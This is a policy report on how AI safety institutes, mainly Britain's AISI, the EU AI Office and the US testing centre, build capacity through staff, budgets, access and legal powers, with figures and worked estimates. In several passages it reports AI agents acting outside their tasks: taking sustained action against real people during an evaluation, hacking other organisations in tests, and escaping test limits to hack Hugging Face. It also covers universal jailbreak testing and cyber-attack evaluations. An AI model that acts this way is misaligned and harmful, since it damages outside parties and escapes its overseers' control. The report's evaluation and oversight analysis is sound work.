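# Scaling AI safety institutes: staff, budgets and legal powers

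## What regulatory capacity means for an AI safety institute

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI systems and advises on their risks. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, Japan set up a third in February 2024, and other governments have since created their own. The institutes concentrate on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Most have no power to regulate and rely on companies to let them examine models.

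Regulatory capacity is a government's ability to find out what AI companies are doing, judge the risk and get them to act on it. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) told policymakers to "urgently build up regulatory capacity", partly because regulators have limited expertise and access to information. That advice doesn't settle what to build first. A government can hire researchers, spend more, pass a law, borrow experts or pay universities, and these steps have different effects. Effective regulatory capacity, the part that changes what companies do, matters most, and headcount and budget are poor guides to it.

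### One evaluation, from access to report

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), known until February 2025 as the AI Safety Institute, runs evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how well its safeguards work. Some evaluations test whether a model can break into a simulated computer network, called a cyber range.

AISI spent five months designing, building and securing a cyber range named Zero Energy, as Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber-defence agency, reviewed the design. Unlike earlier ranges, Zero Energy contained no weak path for the model to find, and its defences followed many of the practices that security professionals recommend.

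OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, then gave AISI a version of its GPT-6.2 Astra model before release, with the cyber safeguards switched off. With the safeguards on, the model might have refused to attack anything, and the testers could not have measured its skill. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) notes that results from this version do not describe the product that the public uses.

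Testing ran from 10 to 13 November 2026. The model broke into the network in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168 in model usage. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every attempt. Twelve runs of that length would not fit into four days one after another, so the testers must have run several at once, on a range that was ready when they received the model.

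OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November and gave it the company's own "Critical" rating for cyber capability. AISI published its results on 1 December and said they supported the rating. The NCSC told organisations to reassess their resilience at once. Companies can also publish AISI's results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for the previous model, has sections on AISI's evaluations of that model's alignment and of how well people can monitor it.

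### Institute and regulator

AISI gave no orders at any point in this sequence. OpenAI chose whether to hand over the model, in what form and for how long. If the results had been far more alarming, AISI could have told OpenAI, ministers and eventually the public, but it could not have delayed the launch. A regulator, by contrast, has statutory authority, meaning powers that legislation gives it, such as demanding documents, requiring access to a model or imposing fines.

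Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024), in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, compared the British, American and Japanese institutes and found three common traits: they were technical government institutions, they had a clear mandate for the safety of advanced AI, and they had no regulatory powers. Their work centred on evaluations but also included research, standards and international cooperation. The EU AI Office, which opened in early 2024, did many of the same things but also regulated, so Araujo and colleagues treated it as a separate kind of body. Their study describes how the institutes were set up as of 2024 and does not measure whether the arrangement worked.

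There is a case for keeping testers and enforcers separate, because a company may well show more to people who cannot fine it. Araujo and colleagues described the institutes' relations with industry as productively close, but also reported the worry that the institutes might lose their impartiality as a result.

| Body | Legal form | Power over AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| AISI (United Kingdom) | Directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | None to compel access; companies share models voluntarily |
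| EU AI Office | Part of the European Commission | Enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models; providers of the most capable ones must assess and reduce risks and report serious incidents |
| CAISSI (United States), called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025 and then CAISI until it took its present name in 2026 | Testing centre in the Commerce Department | No regulatory powers when Araujo and colleagues described it in 2024; tests by agreement with companies |

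### The parts of capacity

Regulatory capacity has five parts: skilled people, money and computing, access to models and information, legal power to compel action, and independence.

Without technical staff who can build and run evaluations, an institute can only read what companies write about themselves. It needs these researchers and engineers continuously, because tests become less useful as models improve. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's model had become the first to complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. That network was small and weakly defended, and AISI concluded that it would soon need better-defended test environments, or ranges, to tell the best models apart. One of these, Zero Energy, was beaten the first time AISI tried it on the new models. AISI's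 chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer". A team that stays the same size and builds tests at the same pace can therefore fall behind.

Money buys salaries, contractors and computing. Too little computing leads an institute to underestimate a model's abilities and the danger it poses. In the April tests, AISI let each attempt use up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes), and the Anthropic model was still improving at that limit. An institute that could afford only a tenth as much would have reported a weaker model. But computing was not the main expense in every test. If the median is a fair guide, all 12 of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on Zero Energy cost about $2,000 in model usage, a tiny amount compared with the cost of five months of work by specialists.

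Pre-deployment access lets an institute test a model before the company releases it. Without it, the institute has to wait and test the public version, as any customer could. It can still warn people, but by then the model is in use. Access can also be partial. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) observe in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information about it and little time, which can make their findings less rigorous and less certain. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks companies for "appropriate" access but does not specify what that means in practice.

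Legal power matters most when a company refuses to cooperate. Under a voluntary agreement, a company gives access by choice and can withdraw it, so the institute cannot compel a company that refuses access or ignores a finding. But a regulator without enough experts can end up using only part of its legal power. The EU's AI Act, for example, places its heaviest duties on models that carry "systemic risk". The European Commission may designate a model because of its capabilities, or it may rely on a presumption that covers any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, expected the Commission to rely mainly on the presumption, since an office with scarce resources needs a clear cut-off. He also pointed out that newer "reasoning" models gain ability from computing that they use after this training, which the cut-off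 may miss. If he is right, the EU will use its power narrowly because it lacks the people to judge capabilities. He made this forecast before the rules took effect, but the mechanism is plausible for any regulator that is short of experts.

Schuett and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the theory of regulation. They advise governments to begin with broad principles, such as a duty to make frontier systems safe and secure, because detailed rules would soon go out of date. However, they add that principles cost more to enforce than rules. Someone has to understand each company's precautions well enough to decide whether they are adequate.

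Independence is harder to observe than the other parts of regulatory capacity. An institute may lack it and still run excellent tests, but outsiders then have little reason to believe a reassuring result. The usual fear is regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Voluntary access creates this pressure even when everyone is honest, because a company that an institute embarrasses may not share its next model. The need for expertise adds to the pressure. AISI lists former OpenAI and Google DeepMind staff among its senior leaders, and it would be hard to find people who know the technology as well but have never worked for its makers. A directorate inside a ministry also faces political pressure because it answers to ministers.

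### Five measures and what they are meant to change

More technical staff should let an institute run harder tests on more models and replace tests that are no longer useful. A larger budget pays for those staff, computing and outside firms such as SpecterOps, but it helps only if it is spent well, and governments cannot always hire at the salaries they can offer. Statutory authority is meant to require companies to give access that would otherwise be voluntary, and to impose consequences for ignoring what the testers find.

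Secondments and university partnerships can give an institute expertise it struggles to hire, but they give the government no new right to see a model. In a secondment, a person works temporarily for one organisation while still employed by another, so an institute can have an experienced engineer perhaps within weeks, where recruitment would take many months. If the employer is an AI company, the institute gains knowledge but risks some of its independence. A university partnership brings in specialists and research that the institute could not sustain alone. AISI, for instance, funds outside researchers through a grants programme.

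The value of each measure also depends on what the body already has. Ten more engineers would help an office that can demand any model but has nobody to test it far more than an institute whose engineers are already waiting for a model. A ranking of the measures that holds for London may therefore not hold for Brussels or Washington.

### Inputs, outputs and outcomes

Inputs are mainly the staff and budget a government provides. Outputs are what the institute produces, such as completed evaluations and information about a model that the government did not have before. Outcomes are changes in company conduct and, ultimately, harm avoided.

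Inputs are easy to count, and governments like to announce them. AISI describes itself largely by its inputs, which include more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. Outputs are a little harder to find, but techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) records evaluations of over 30 models in two years. Evidence of outcomes is much thinner. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) calls AISI "highly effective", citing dozens of vulnerabilities it identified, the spread of its testing software to other organisations and its success in bringing technical talent into government. The talent is an input and the vulnerabilities are an output, but showing an effect on companies' conduct would require knowing how many of those vulnerabilities they fixed and whether they would have found them anyway.

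AISI's access to unreleased models was interrupted in autumn 2026, although its legal status had not changed and nobody had cut its staff or budget. In late September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews. The stated aim, according to a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), was to ensure that US systems were secure before anyone shared the models with partners. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, noted that Anthropic had now declined to submit a model twice within a month. The administration then reversed its request, as The Straits Times reported in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), and by Cavanaugh and Camilleri's count the interruption lasted 17 days. If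 the British Treasury had doubled AISI's budget on the day of the White House request, AISI could have tested more models that were already public, but it still would not have received any unreleased models from either company.

AISI also faced an internal obstacle at the time. In August it had reported that AI agents in one of its own cyber evaluations had taken sustained action against real people, outside their task. It paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and moved several teams onto security work, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). By 1 October, in the middle of the 17 days, it could resume most of its testing. For some weeks, a well-staffed institute produced less of its most important output because its staff were making the tests safe to run. More engineers might have shortened that pause, but they would not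 have helped with the White House.

Outputs can also rise without any change in outcomes. The Zero Energy report came two weeks after the launch and confirmed a rating OpenAI had already given its own model. If the report had an effect, it came through the NCSC's warning to the organisations that might be attacked.

A small evaluator with no legal powers can sometimes find a fault and get a company to fix it before release, an outcome the larger effort did not visibly achieve. SecureBio, an independent group that tests models for their usefulness in biological attacks, got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October and gave OpenAI its preliminary findings four days later. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early variant of the model, running without the separate filters that normally screen its conversations, rarely refused requests for help in evading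 biological screening. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant, which refused every such request. This result depended on early access, a specific and fixable fault, and a company willing to act. The variants with full production safeguards had refused these requests all along, so the fix strengthened a second line of defence, and nobody can say how much harm it prevented.

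## Published estimates of the capacity needed and what each measure adds

Published estimates mostly cover how many people an AI safety institute should employ and what it would cost. They help a government write a budget but not choose which addition to make first. A government can't tell from a target of 150 engineers, for example, what it would lose by hiring 75, or whether it would do better to hire 75 and pass a law that compels companies to hand over their models. It would need an estimate of what each measure adds, which is much harder to produce.

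### The price of a larger American centre

*A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a Federation of American Scientists memo, proposes turning the US testing centre, then called CAISI, into a much larger body called "CAISI+". The memo was written during a six-month, part-time policy fellowship. CAISI+ would have 80-150 technical staff and cost $155-275 million to set up and $67-155 million a year to run. CAISI had $10 million a year in mid-2025, so even the lowest running cost would be nearly seven times that budget.

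Dividing the low budget by the low headcount gives about $0.84 million a year per technical employee, and dividing the high budget by the high headcount gives $1.03 million. This assumes the larger budget goes with the larger staff, which seems the natural reading. No civil servant would earn close to that, so most of the money must go to something other than technical employees' pay.

Some of the budget pays non-technical staff. The memo divides the workforce into technical research (40-60%), security operations such as attacking models to find their weaknesses (25-35%), policy (10-15%) and support (15-20%). If research and security operations both count as technical, they make up 65-75% of the total. A centre with 80 technical staff would then employ about 107-123 people, and one with 150 would employ about 200-231. The budget would be $0.54-0.78 million per employee, which is still several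 times a good salary.

Much of the remainder presumably goes to computing and security. Some tests require a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the model. An institute holding the weights of a leading model becomes a target for foreign intelligence services. The memo therefore calls for a core facility cut off from outside networks and built to "Security Level 5", a standard from the research organisation RAND for resisting attacks by states. It cites an estimate that the facility would need 128 to 512 advanced processors, far fewer than the 16,000 Meta used to train its Llama 3.1 405B model. Less sensitive tests could run on computers at the Department of Energy's national laboratories.

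The Federation of American Scientists proposes that Congress first authorise the centre for five years. Spread over that period, the set-up cost adds $31-55 million a year and brings the annual total to about $1.2-1.4 million per technical employee. Five years at full strength would cost between $490 million and $1.05 billion. The actual cost would be lower, because under the memo's timetable the centre would not recruit its technical staff or begin building the secure facility until months 12 to 18.

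AISI, a working institute, provides a check on the memo's budget estimate. It has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, or at most $0.83 million per technical employee at the memo's exchange rate. That is very close to the lower American figure, so the annual budget looks realistic. The check isn't fully independent, because the memo lists AISI's initial funding as a point of comparison.

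The price is realistic, but the memo doesn't show that the centre needs to be this large or that it would be large enough. It doesn't say how many models need testing or how many weeks each test takes. It also credits the existing CAISI with "consistently" producing rigorous evaluations on its $10 million. If that is right, the case for spending seven to fifteen times as much depends on tests that CAISI cannot run at all, such as those that need the model's weights.

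The memo argues that the centre would need a sufficiently secure facility to host the weights of leading models without an unacceptable risk of theft, however many evaluators it employed. The benefits of spending therefore come in steps. Additional engineers may add little until the facility opens, and then all of them can do work that was previously off limits.

The costing also mostly excludes legal powers. The author thinks existing law may be enough for the centre's core work and asks the White House to study whether the centre needs more authority, including powers to subpoena companies or require access to their models. The $67-155 million a year would therefore pay for a large institute that starts with voluntary agreements. Several bills in Congress would go further and include their own funding figures.

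### How many people Brussels needs

European estimates are given in staff numbers rather than money. In early 2024 the European Commission estimated that the AI Office would need 100 full-time posts, according to a presentation in Council of the EU records. The Commission planned to recruit 80 people and transfer 20 internally (Euronews, 2024).

By the end of that year, Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament who had worked on the AI Act, wanted twice that number for one part of the office. *Getting serious about AI rules* (Voss, 2024) called for more than 200 staff by the end of 2025 in units A2 and A3, which deal with compliance and safety. Voss based the figure on the Commission's promise of 200 people by the same date for the team that enforces the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, because he thought the AI rules deserved the same ambition.

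Voss also compared the EU with Britain, but this comparison is weaker. He wrote that the United Kingdom had five times the EU's capacity for AI oversight, a ratio he got by comparing the British institute's entire staff of over 150 with the 30 or so people in Brussels who were implementing the AI Act. Using the AI Office's whole staff of about 85 would have given a ratio of less than two. Neither ratio isolates the people who can test a model. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that the British institute employed around 250 people in August 2025, of whom only about 90 were technical.

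The platform team is a better match, since it also enforces a law from inside the Commission. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, recounts that the Commission opened proceedings against X within months of the platform rules taking effect in August 2023, and later against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta. None of these cases led to a fine in the first year. He believes that platforms nevertheless took the law more seriously once they saw the Commission asking questions and publishing preliminary findings, though he does not measure the change. He also points out that the team had years of experience in competition law. Two hundred people without that experience might achieve a good deal less.

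More recently, the think tank Pour Demain judged the AI Office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models. Christoph reports this figure without the calculation behind it, so for now it is a recommendation from people who follow the subject closely. It may be based on an estimate of the workload or on an analogy like the one Voss used, and the two would deserve different amounts of trust.

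Pour Demain wants 160 staff for supervising models alone. Transformer reported in 2025 that the AI Office had more than 125 staff and planned to recruit 35 more by the end of the year, which also makes 160, but that total would have covered all the office's work, including international cooperation and AI for public benefit. The office had more than 140 staff in 2026, with over 40 in the safety unit, according to Commissioner Henna Virkkunen's reply to a member of the European Parliament, reported in Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Subtracting the safety unit's staff from Pour Demain's target gives a shortfall of about 120, but people outside the unit also supervise models.

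Other figures are less well sourced. According to GPAI Oversight, a website with no named author, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake called for 100 people in the safety unit and 200 for implementation as a whole. The two led work on the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice. Voss gave the same figure of 200 a year or more earlier. Several experts may have reached the same judgement separately, or they may have repeated one round number.

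In November 2025, the European Commission proposed giving the AI Office the new job of supervising certain AI systems, such as products that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The Commission's *AI Omnibus* (2025), a presentation to national officials the following month, estimates that this would take 53 extra full-time posts, compared with 117 if the member states did the same work. Moving the legal responsibility to Brussels would therefore save 64 posts, more than half, by the Commission's estimate. This is the only one of the European figures that compares two ways of doing the same task.

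There is good reason to expect a saving, because 27 countries sharing 117 posts would have about four people each, many of them learning about the same few companies. But the Commission's estimate was a forecast, made while it was arguing for a transfer of power to itself. The estimate shows that the need for staff depends partly on how the law divides the work, but it does not establish that the ratio is two to one.

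The Commission said it could fill 15 of the 53 posts by moving people internally, which leaves 38 new posts. In July 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that the AI Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. These may be the same posts. If so, the posts came with new duties, and the office's capacity to supervise frontier models grew by less than the reported increase implies.

Voss's target, at least, was not based on an estimate of the work to be done. By mid-September 2025, 27 AI companies had signed the EU's code of practice, so as a rough check, 160 supervisors would mean about six per company and 200 would mean seven or eight. Six people might be plenty for a small developer and far too few for OpenAI. A proper workload estimate would list the models that companies release in a year, the tests each model needs and the specialist time each test takes. AISI's five months of work on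 the Zero Energy cyber range would be one entry. The estimate would also show which assumption to change when companies begin releasing models twice as often.

### A percentage for each measure

The *Regulatory Capacity Threshold Model* page of the Longterm Wiki, an online reference work on AI and the long-term future, gives each measure its own percentage: +50% for tripling staff, +30% for regulatory authority, +20% for secondments and +15% for partnerships. The page gives no source for these figures. Anthropic's model Claude writes most of the wiki, so they may only be the model's guesses.

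These numbers are therefore not evidence about staff or laws. They are worth examining as an example because a minister would like a ranked list with percentages, and the same faults could easily appear in a government document.

The model defines capacity as a product:

capacity = human capital × authority × scope

Multiplying the factors is partly right, because when one falls to zero the others cannot make up for it. AISI's engineers, for example, could not make up for losing access to unreleased models while the White House request stood. But the formula also gives any body without legal authority a capacity of zero. SecureBio has no legal authority, yet it got OpenAI to correct a fault in GPT-6.2 Astra before release. A better formula would include a term for the access and influence that companies grant voluntarily.

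The page also doesn't follow its own formula. Its three scores for the United States multiply to 0.009, yet it reports a capacity of 0.15-0.20, around 17 to 22 times as much. Three scores of about 0.21 each would multiply to 0.009, so the reported figure looks more like a typical score than a product of three. The calculation may have used an average somewhere. The error in this starting point is larger than the effect of any measure on the list.

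A second problem is that the +50% is ambiguous. The page applies it to the growth rate of capacity, which it takes to be 15% a year without new measures. The new rate could be 22.5%, if 15% is raised by half, or 65%, if 50 percentage points are added. Both readings are defensible, and they lead to very different projections of capacity.

The model tracks the ratio of government capacity to industry capability, and it assumes that industry capability doubles every year. To find the ratio after three years, one multiplies the starting ratio by the yearly growth of capacity, divides by the yearly growth of industry, and does this three times. Starting from 0.20 with no new measures:

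0.20 × (1.15 ÷ 2)³ = 0.038

The table repeats the calculation for both readings of the +50%, and for all four measures together, assuming the other percentages work the same way. In the last column, industry grows by 50% a year instead of doubling.

| Measures | Growth of capacity per year | Ratio after three years, industry doubling yearly | Ratio after three years, industry growing 50% yearly |
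|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 0.038 | 0.090 |
| Triple staff, +50% of the growth rate | 22.5% | 0.046 | 0.109 |
| Triple staff, +50 percentage points | 65% | 0.112 | 0.266 |
| All four, +115% of the growth rate | 32.25% | 0.058 | 0.137 |
| All four, +115 percentage points | 130% | 0.304 | 0.721 |

If a government took every measure on the list, its position relative to industry would still fall from 0.20 to 0.058 on the smaller reading, but would rise to 0.304 on the larger one. Whether the programme succeeds therefore depends on how one ambiguous plus sign is read. The assumption about industry growth matters almost as much. On the larger reading, tripling the staff would be enough to improve the ratio if industry capability grew by 50% a year, but the ratio would fall by nearly half if industry capability doubled each year.

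The larger reading fits the formula better. If capacity is proportional to human capital, and human capital is proportional to staff, then tripling staff triples capacity. Tripling staff over three years requires growth of about 44% a year. Together with the 15% growth already assumed in the model, this increases capacity by about 66% a year, almost the same as the 65% in the table. On the smaller reading, tripling staff leaves capacity only 21% higher after three years than it would have been anyway.

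That is possible, because new recruits need training, managers and models to test. Twenty-one per cent could even be closer to the truth for an institute that is short of access to models rather than staff. But the formula would then need a term for diminishing returns, and someone would have to measure it, because neither figure establishes its size.

The list also counts some things twice. A seconded engineer belongs to the technical team during the posting, so secondments fall under human capital, which the +50% already covers. The same is true of university researchers who build tests for an institute. A separate problem is that the bonus for "regulatory authority" is fixed, so a power to demand documents counts as much as a power to stop a release.

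The ratio rests on the doubtful assumption that oversight capacity must grow as fast as what it oversees. It would stay at 0.20 only if government capacity also doubled every year, which is nearly seven times the growth the model assumes for it. But some tests still work on more capable AI models, and a legal duty can apply to a stronger model without more lawyers. Other tests go out of date quickly. Cyber ranges that could tell models apart in April 2026 were too easy by the autumn. The work probably grows at different rates for different kinds of test, which a single doubling rate hides.

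### What a defensible estimate would need

Capacity can't be observed directly, so an estimate of what a measure adds should start with an outcome that can be, such as the share of new frontier models that an institute tests before release, the share of reported faults that companies fix before launch, or the number of days between receiving a model and sending the developer a first report. The estimate depends on which outcome is chosen, because more engineers might reduce the time to a first report but have no effect on how many companies send their models.

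An estimate of what a measure adds also needs a comparison group, to judge what would have happened without the measure. This is the hard part for AI safety institutes because there are few of them, governments created most of them within a short period, and they differ in staff, money, law and politics. Comparing AISI with the AI Office, for example, cannot show what a hundred engineers add, because the two also operate under different laws.

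The EU has come closest to providing a test of whether legal powers increase disclosure. On 2 August 2026 the AI Office gained the power to demand documents, require access to models and fine providers. Researchers could compare how much companies disclosed to the EU before and after that date with how much the same companies disclosed to a country that passed no such law. If disclosure rose in the EU but not in the other country, the new powers would be the likely cause.

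Even this test has problems. The AI Office was adding its 38 people at about the same time, so a change in August could come from the powers, the staff or both. Fortune reported that only days earlier, OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their models had hacked other organisations during tests, which would have made companies in every country more forthcoming or more guarded. The law may also affect the comparison countries. According to Transformer, some frontier developers have shown interest in using the EU's code as their worldwide standard. If they do, European law would also change what companies tell the UK government, and the comparison would understate the law's effect.

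The CAISI+ memo proposes yearly performance reports to Congress and, after three years, an independent assessment by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal bodies. The assessment would be far more useful if the centre recorded its outcomes before the new funding arrived. Otherwise the auditors could describe the centre's work in its third year but would have no earlier results to compare it with. Expanding teams at different times would also help. If the centre enlarged its biological testing team a year before its cyber team, the cyber team would serve as a comparison for that year, provided that the two faced similar demands.

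Older regulators offer more to work with, and researchers have measured what extra staff and money did in drug approval and bank supervision.

The last requirement is a stated range, with an explanation of what would put the answer at either end. The Federation of American Scientists gives ranges for costs and staff, which is better practice than a lone figure of 160 or 200, but they describe a smaller and a larger version of the same centre, not uncertainty about what either would achieve. A usable claim about staff might look like this invented example: "Doubling the technical team from 50 to 100 raised the share of models tested before release by 5 to 25 percentage points more than in comparable teams that did not grow." If the gain were 5 points, a minister might do better to spend the money on negotiating access, whereas at 25 points few other uses of the money would do more than hiring.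 The width of the range would indicate how much to spend on finding out more before deciding.

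## United Kingdom: a well-funded institute without legal powers

In April 2023 the British government announced £100 million for a taskforce on the most capable AI models, and that November it turned the taskforce into what is now the AI Security Institute (AISI). By May 2024 the technical team had more than 30 researchers, according to AISI's *Fourth progress report*, and AISI had announced an office in San Francisco, close to several of the companies whose models it tests. By August 2025 it employed around 250 people, about 90 of them in technical roles.

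Growth then seems to have slowed. AISI listed more than 100 technical staff in June 2026, and in October the minister for AI, Narayan (2026), still put the number at "over a hundred" in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*. The actual number could be 20 or 30 higher, but if these figures are taken at face value, the team added about 60 people in the fifteen months to August 2025 and only about ten in the ten months after that.

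A lack of money is unlikely to explain the slowdown. AISI has £66 million a year, and HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026), published on 24 October, includes an additional £120 million for it but gives no period for spending it. The new money would add £40 million a year (about 60%) if spread over three years, or £24 million a year (about 36%) over five. Both figures assume that the existing £66 million a year continues.

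AISI's leadership changed almost completely in 2026. In June its interim director was Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ. By November its directors were Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, gave up her full-time posts at the end of September because of personal circumstances and became vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Geoffrey Irving was AISI's chief scientist in June, but by 13 October, when he gave evidence to MPs, he was co-founder and chief scientist of an organisation called Resolution.

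AISI's place in government is also less clear than it was. Ministers reorganised departments in 2026 and created a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, but at the end of November AISI's website still named the old science department as its home. Narayan works from both the new department and the Cabinet Office, which coordinates work across government. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026) lists senior officials from both on the panel with de Zoete at the 13 October hearing. AISI has no statute of its own, so ministers can move it, merge it or change its job without a new law, though its unclear position may matter little to staff doing technical work such as building a cyber range.

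### Competing with AI companies for staff

AISI hires from the same small group of people as AI companies do. It pays above normal civil service rates, accepts applicants of most nationalities, and can skip some of the standard procedures that slow government recruitment. In 2025 it advertised technical jobs at roughly £65,000 to £145,000 a year. About half of the top figure was a special allowance added to a civil service salary.

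Even so, companies paid far more. In the same year, Anthropic advertised some research posts in London at around £250,000, plus shares. That salary is about £105,000 a year more than AISI's top rate, and the shares can be worth more than the salary if the company does well.

Closing the salary gap would be relatively cheap. Paying 100 technical staff AISI's top rate would cost £14.5 million a year, less than a quarter of its annual budget. Raising them all to £250,000 would cost another £10.5 million a year, which the new £120 million could cover for eleven years. Employer taxes and pensions would add to the cost, and companies could respond by raising their own offers. The bigger difficulty is probably political, because the government would have to justify to other public employees why it pays a hundred researchers much more than the Prime Minister earns.

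AISI has therefore recruited people by offering things that companies and universities find harder to provide. Its staff see unreleased models from several competing developers, while a company's engineers normally see only their own. They also get priority access to computing in public programmes worth more than £1.5 billion. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with attracting top technical people despite its lower salaries, and the numbers support this, at least up to 2025. But if companies stopped sharing unreleased models for a year, AISI would lose one of its main attractions for new staff as well as its most important material.

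People also move from government to AI companies. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the Prime Minister, took a global lobbying role with Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds ambitious research. Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, called this a clear conflict of interest in a letter to Narayan, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026). Clifford did not work for AISI when he took the job, but the case shows how closely government and AI companies overlap at senior level.

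### How long people stay

An institute with a fixed hiring rate can grow by keeping people longer. Once arrivals and departures balance,

steady headcount = yearly hires × average stay in years

An institute that hires 50 people a year can sustain 100 staff if they stay two years on average, or 150 if they stay three. If it can't lengthen the average stay beyond two years, it would need to hire 75 people a year to sustain 150 staff.

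The two routes to 150 do not produce the same amount of work, because new recruits take time to learn the job. Suppose that each needs six months before being fully useful. Someone who stays two years then gives 18 productive months, and someone who stays three years gives 30. The number of fully productive staff is the yearly hires multiplied by the average stay minus half a year:

| Hires a year | Average stay | Steady headcount | Fully productive staff |
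|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 years | 100 | 75 |
| 75 | 2 years | 150 | about 113 |
| 50 | 3 years | 150 | 125 |

Lengthening the stay from two years to three raises headcount by half but productive staff by two thirds. It also spares existing staff the work of interviewing and training 25 more people a year. The six-month training period is an assumption and may be too short for work like the five-month Zero Energy project. A longer training period would make retention even more valuable.

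The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of AISI's recent hiring. Between August 2025 and June 2026 the technical team averaged about 95 people and grew by about ten. If staff stay two years on average, around 40 left during those ten months and AISI hired about 50. If they stay three years, around 26 left and AISI hired about 36. In either case, most of the new hires replaced people who had left.

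The 2026 leadership changes don't show which figure is closer, because they involve only a handful of people and Leung's reasons were personal. The average stay across the whole technical team would be one of the most useful numbers AISI could publish, because it would show whether part of the new £120 million should be spent on keeping staff.

### What the money bought

AISI tested more than 30 models in its first two years and also built tools that other testers now use. The best known is Inspect, a free software framework for running evaluations, released in 2024. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, several other national institutes and independent evaluators have adopted it, including some in the United States. In June 2026 AISI also released parts of the research software behind its own evaluations. With shared tools, a new institute in a smaller country doesn't have to write the same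 software again, and testers who use the same framework can check each other's results more easily. AISI's budget therefore adds some capacity outside Britain that doesn't show up in a count of its own reports.

AISI has also tracked how well companies protect their models. One measure is how long its specialists need to find a "universal jailbreak", a method of getting round a model's safety rules that works for many kinds of forbidden request. CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ as systems advance* reports that this time rose from minutes to several hours between generations of models, though the specialists still got past the safeguards of every system they tested. A delay of several hours hinders a casual user much more than a determined group.

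It is hard to establish how much of that improvement is due to AISI, since companies have their own reasons to make jailbreaks harder. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* states that companies use AISI's findings to strengthen their safeguards. Two companies have given details. In September 2025, Anthropic said that British and American government testers had found a universal jailbreak that led it to restructure part of its safeguards rather than patch the single flaw. OpenAI said the same month that AISI had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its protections against biological misuse, and that some of these reports had led to engineering fixes.

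These accounts are the best evidence that AISI changes what companies do, and are better than a count of evaluations because they describe the actual changes. But they come from the companies, which chose what to publish and had an interest in appearing cooperative. A company that did nothing about a serious finding would be unlikely to write about it. Still, the accounts show that AISI, like SecureBio, has got companies to fix faults without any legal power.

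### Access on the companies' terms

AISI's record on access to models is more mixed. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, companies agreed to government testing. In April 2024, Politico reported that most of the leading developers had still not let AISI examine models before release. Access improved over the following year, but in August 2025 TIME reported that Google DeepMind had given AISI its Gemini 2.5 Pro model only after releasing it publicly. The companies faced no legal consequences in either case because they had broken no law.

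The White House, not the companies, caused the 17-day interruption of autumn 2026. By 12 October AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, "following work with leading AI developers and the US Government" (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026). With this diplomatic wording, the Cabinet Office acknowledged that a foreign government had become part of the arrangement.

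Access can also be too short. AISI's four days with GPT-6.2 Astra were enough because the cyber range was ready and the result was clear. If the result had been ambiguous, AISI would have had little time to design a second test and no right to demand more.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, whose MPs oversee the new business and science department, published *Guardrails for growth* on 18 November 2026. The report lists three things that voluntary cooperation cannot guarantee: access to new models before release, disclosure of incidents, and action when AISI and a company disagree about safety. The episodes of 2024, 2025 and 2026 all concern access. Incidents became a public issue in July 2026, when OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. In her letter, Onwurah asked Narayan what reporting requirements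 existed and whether they were adequate.

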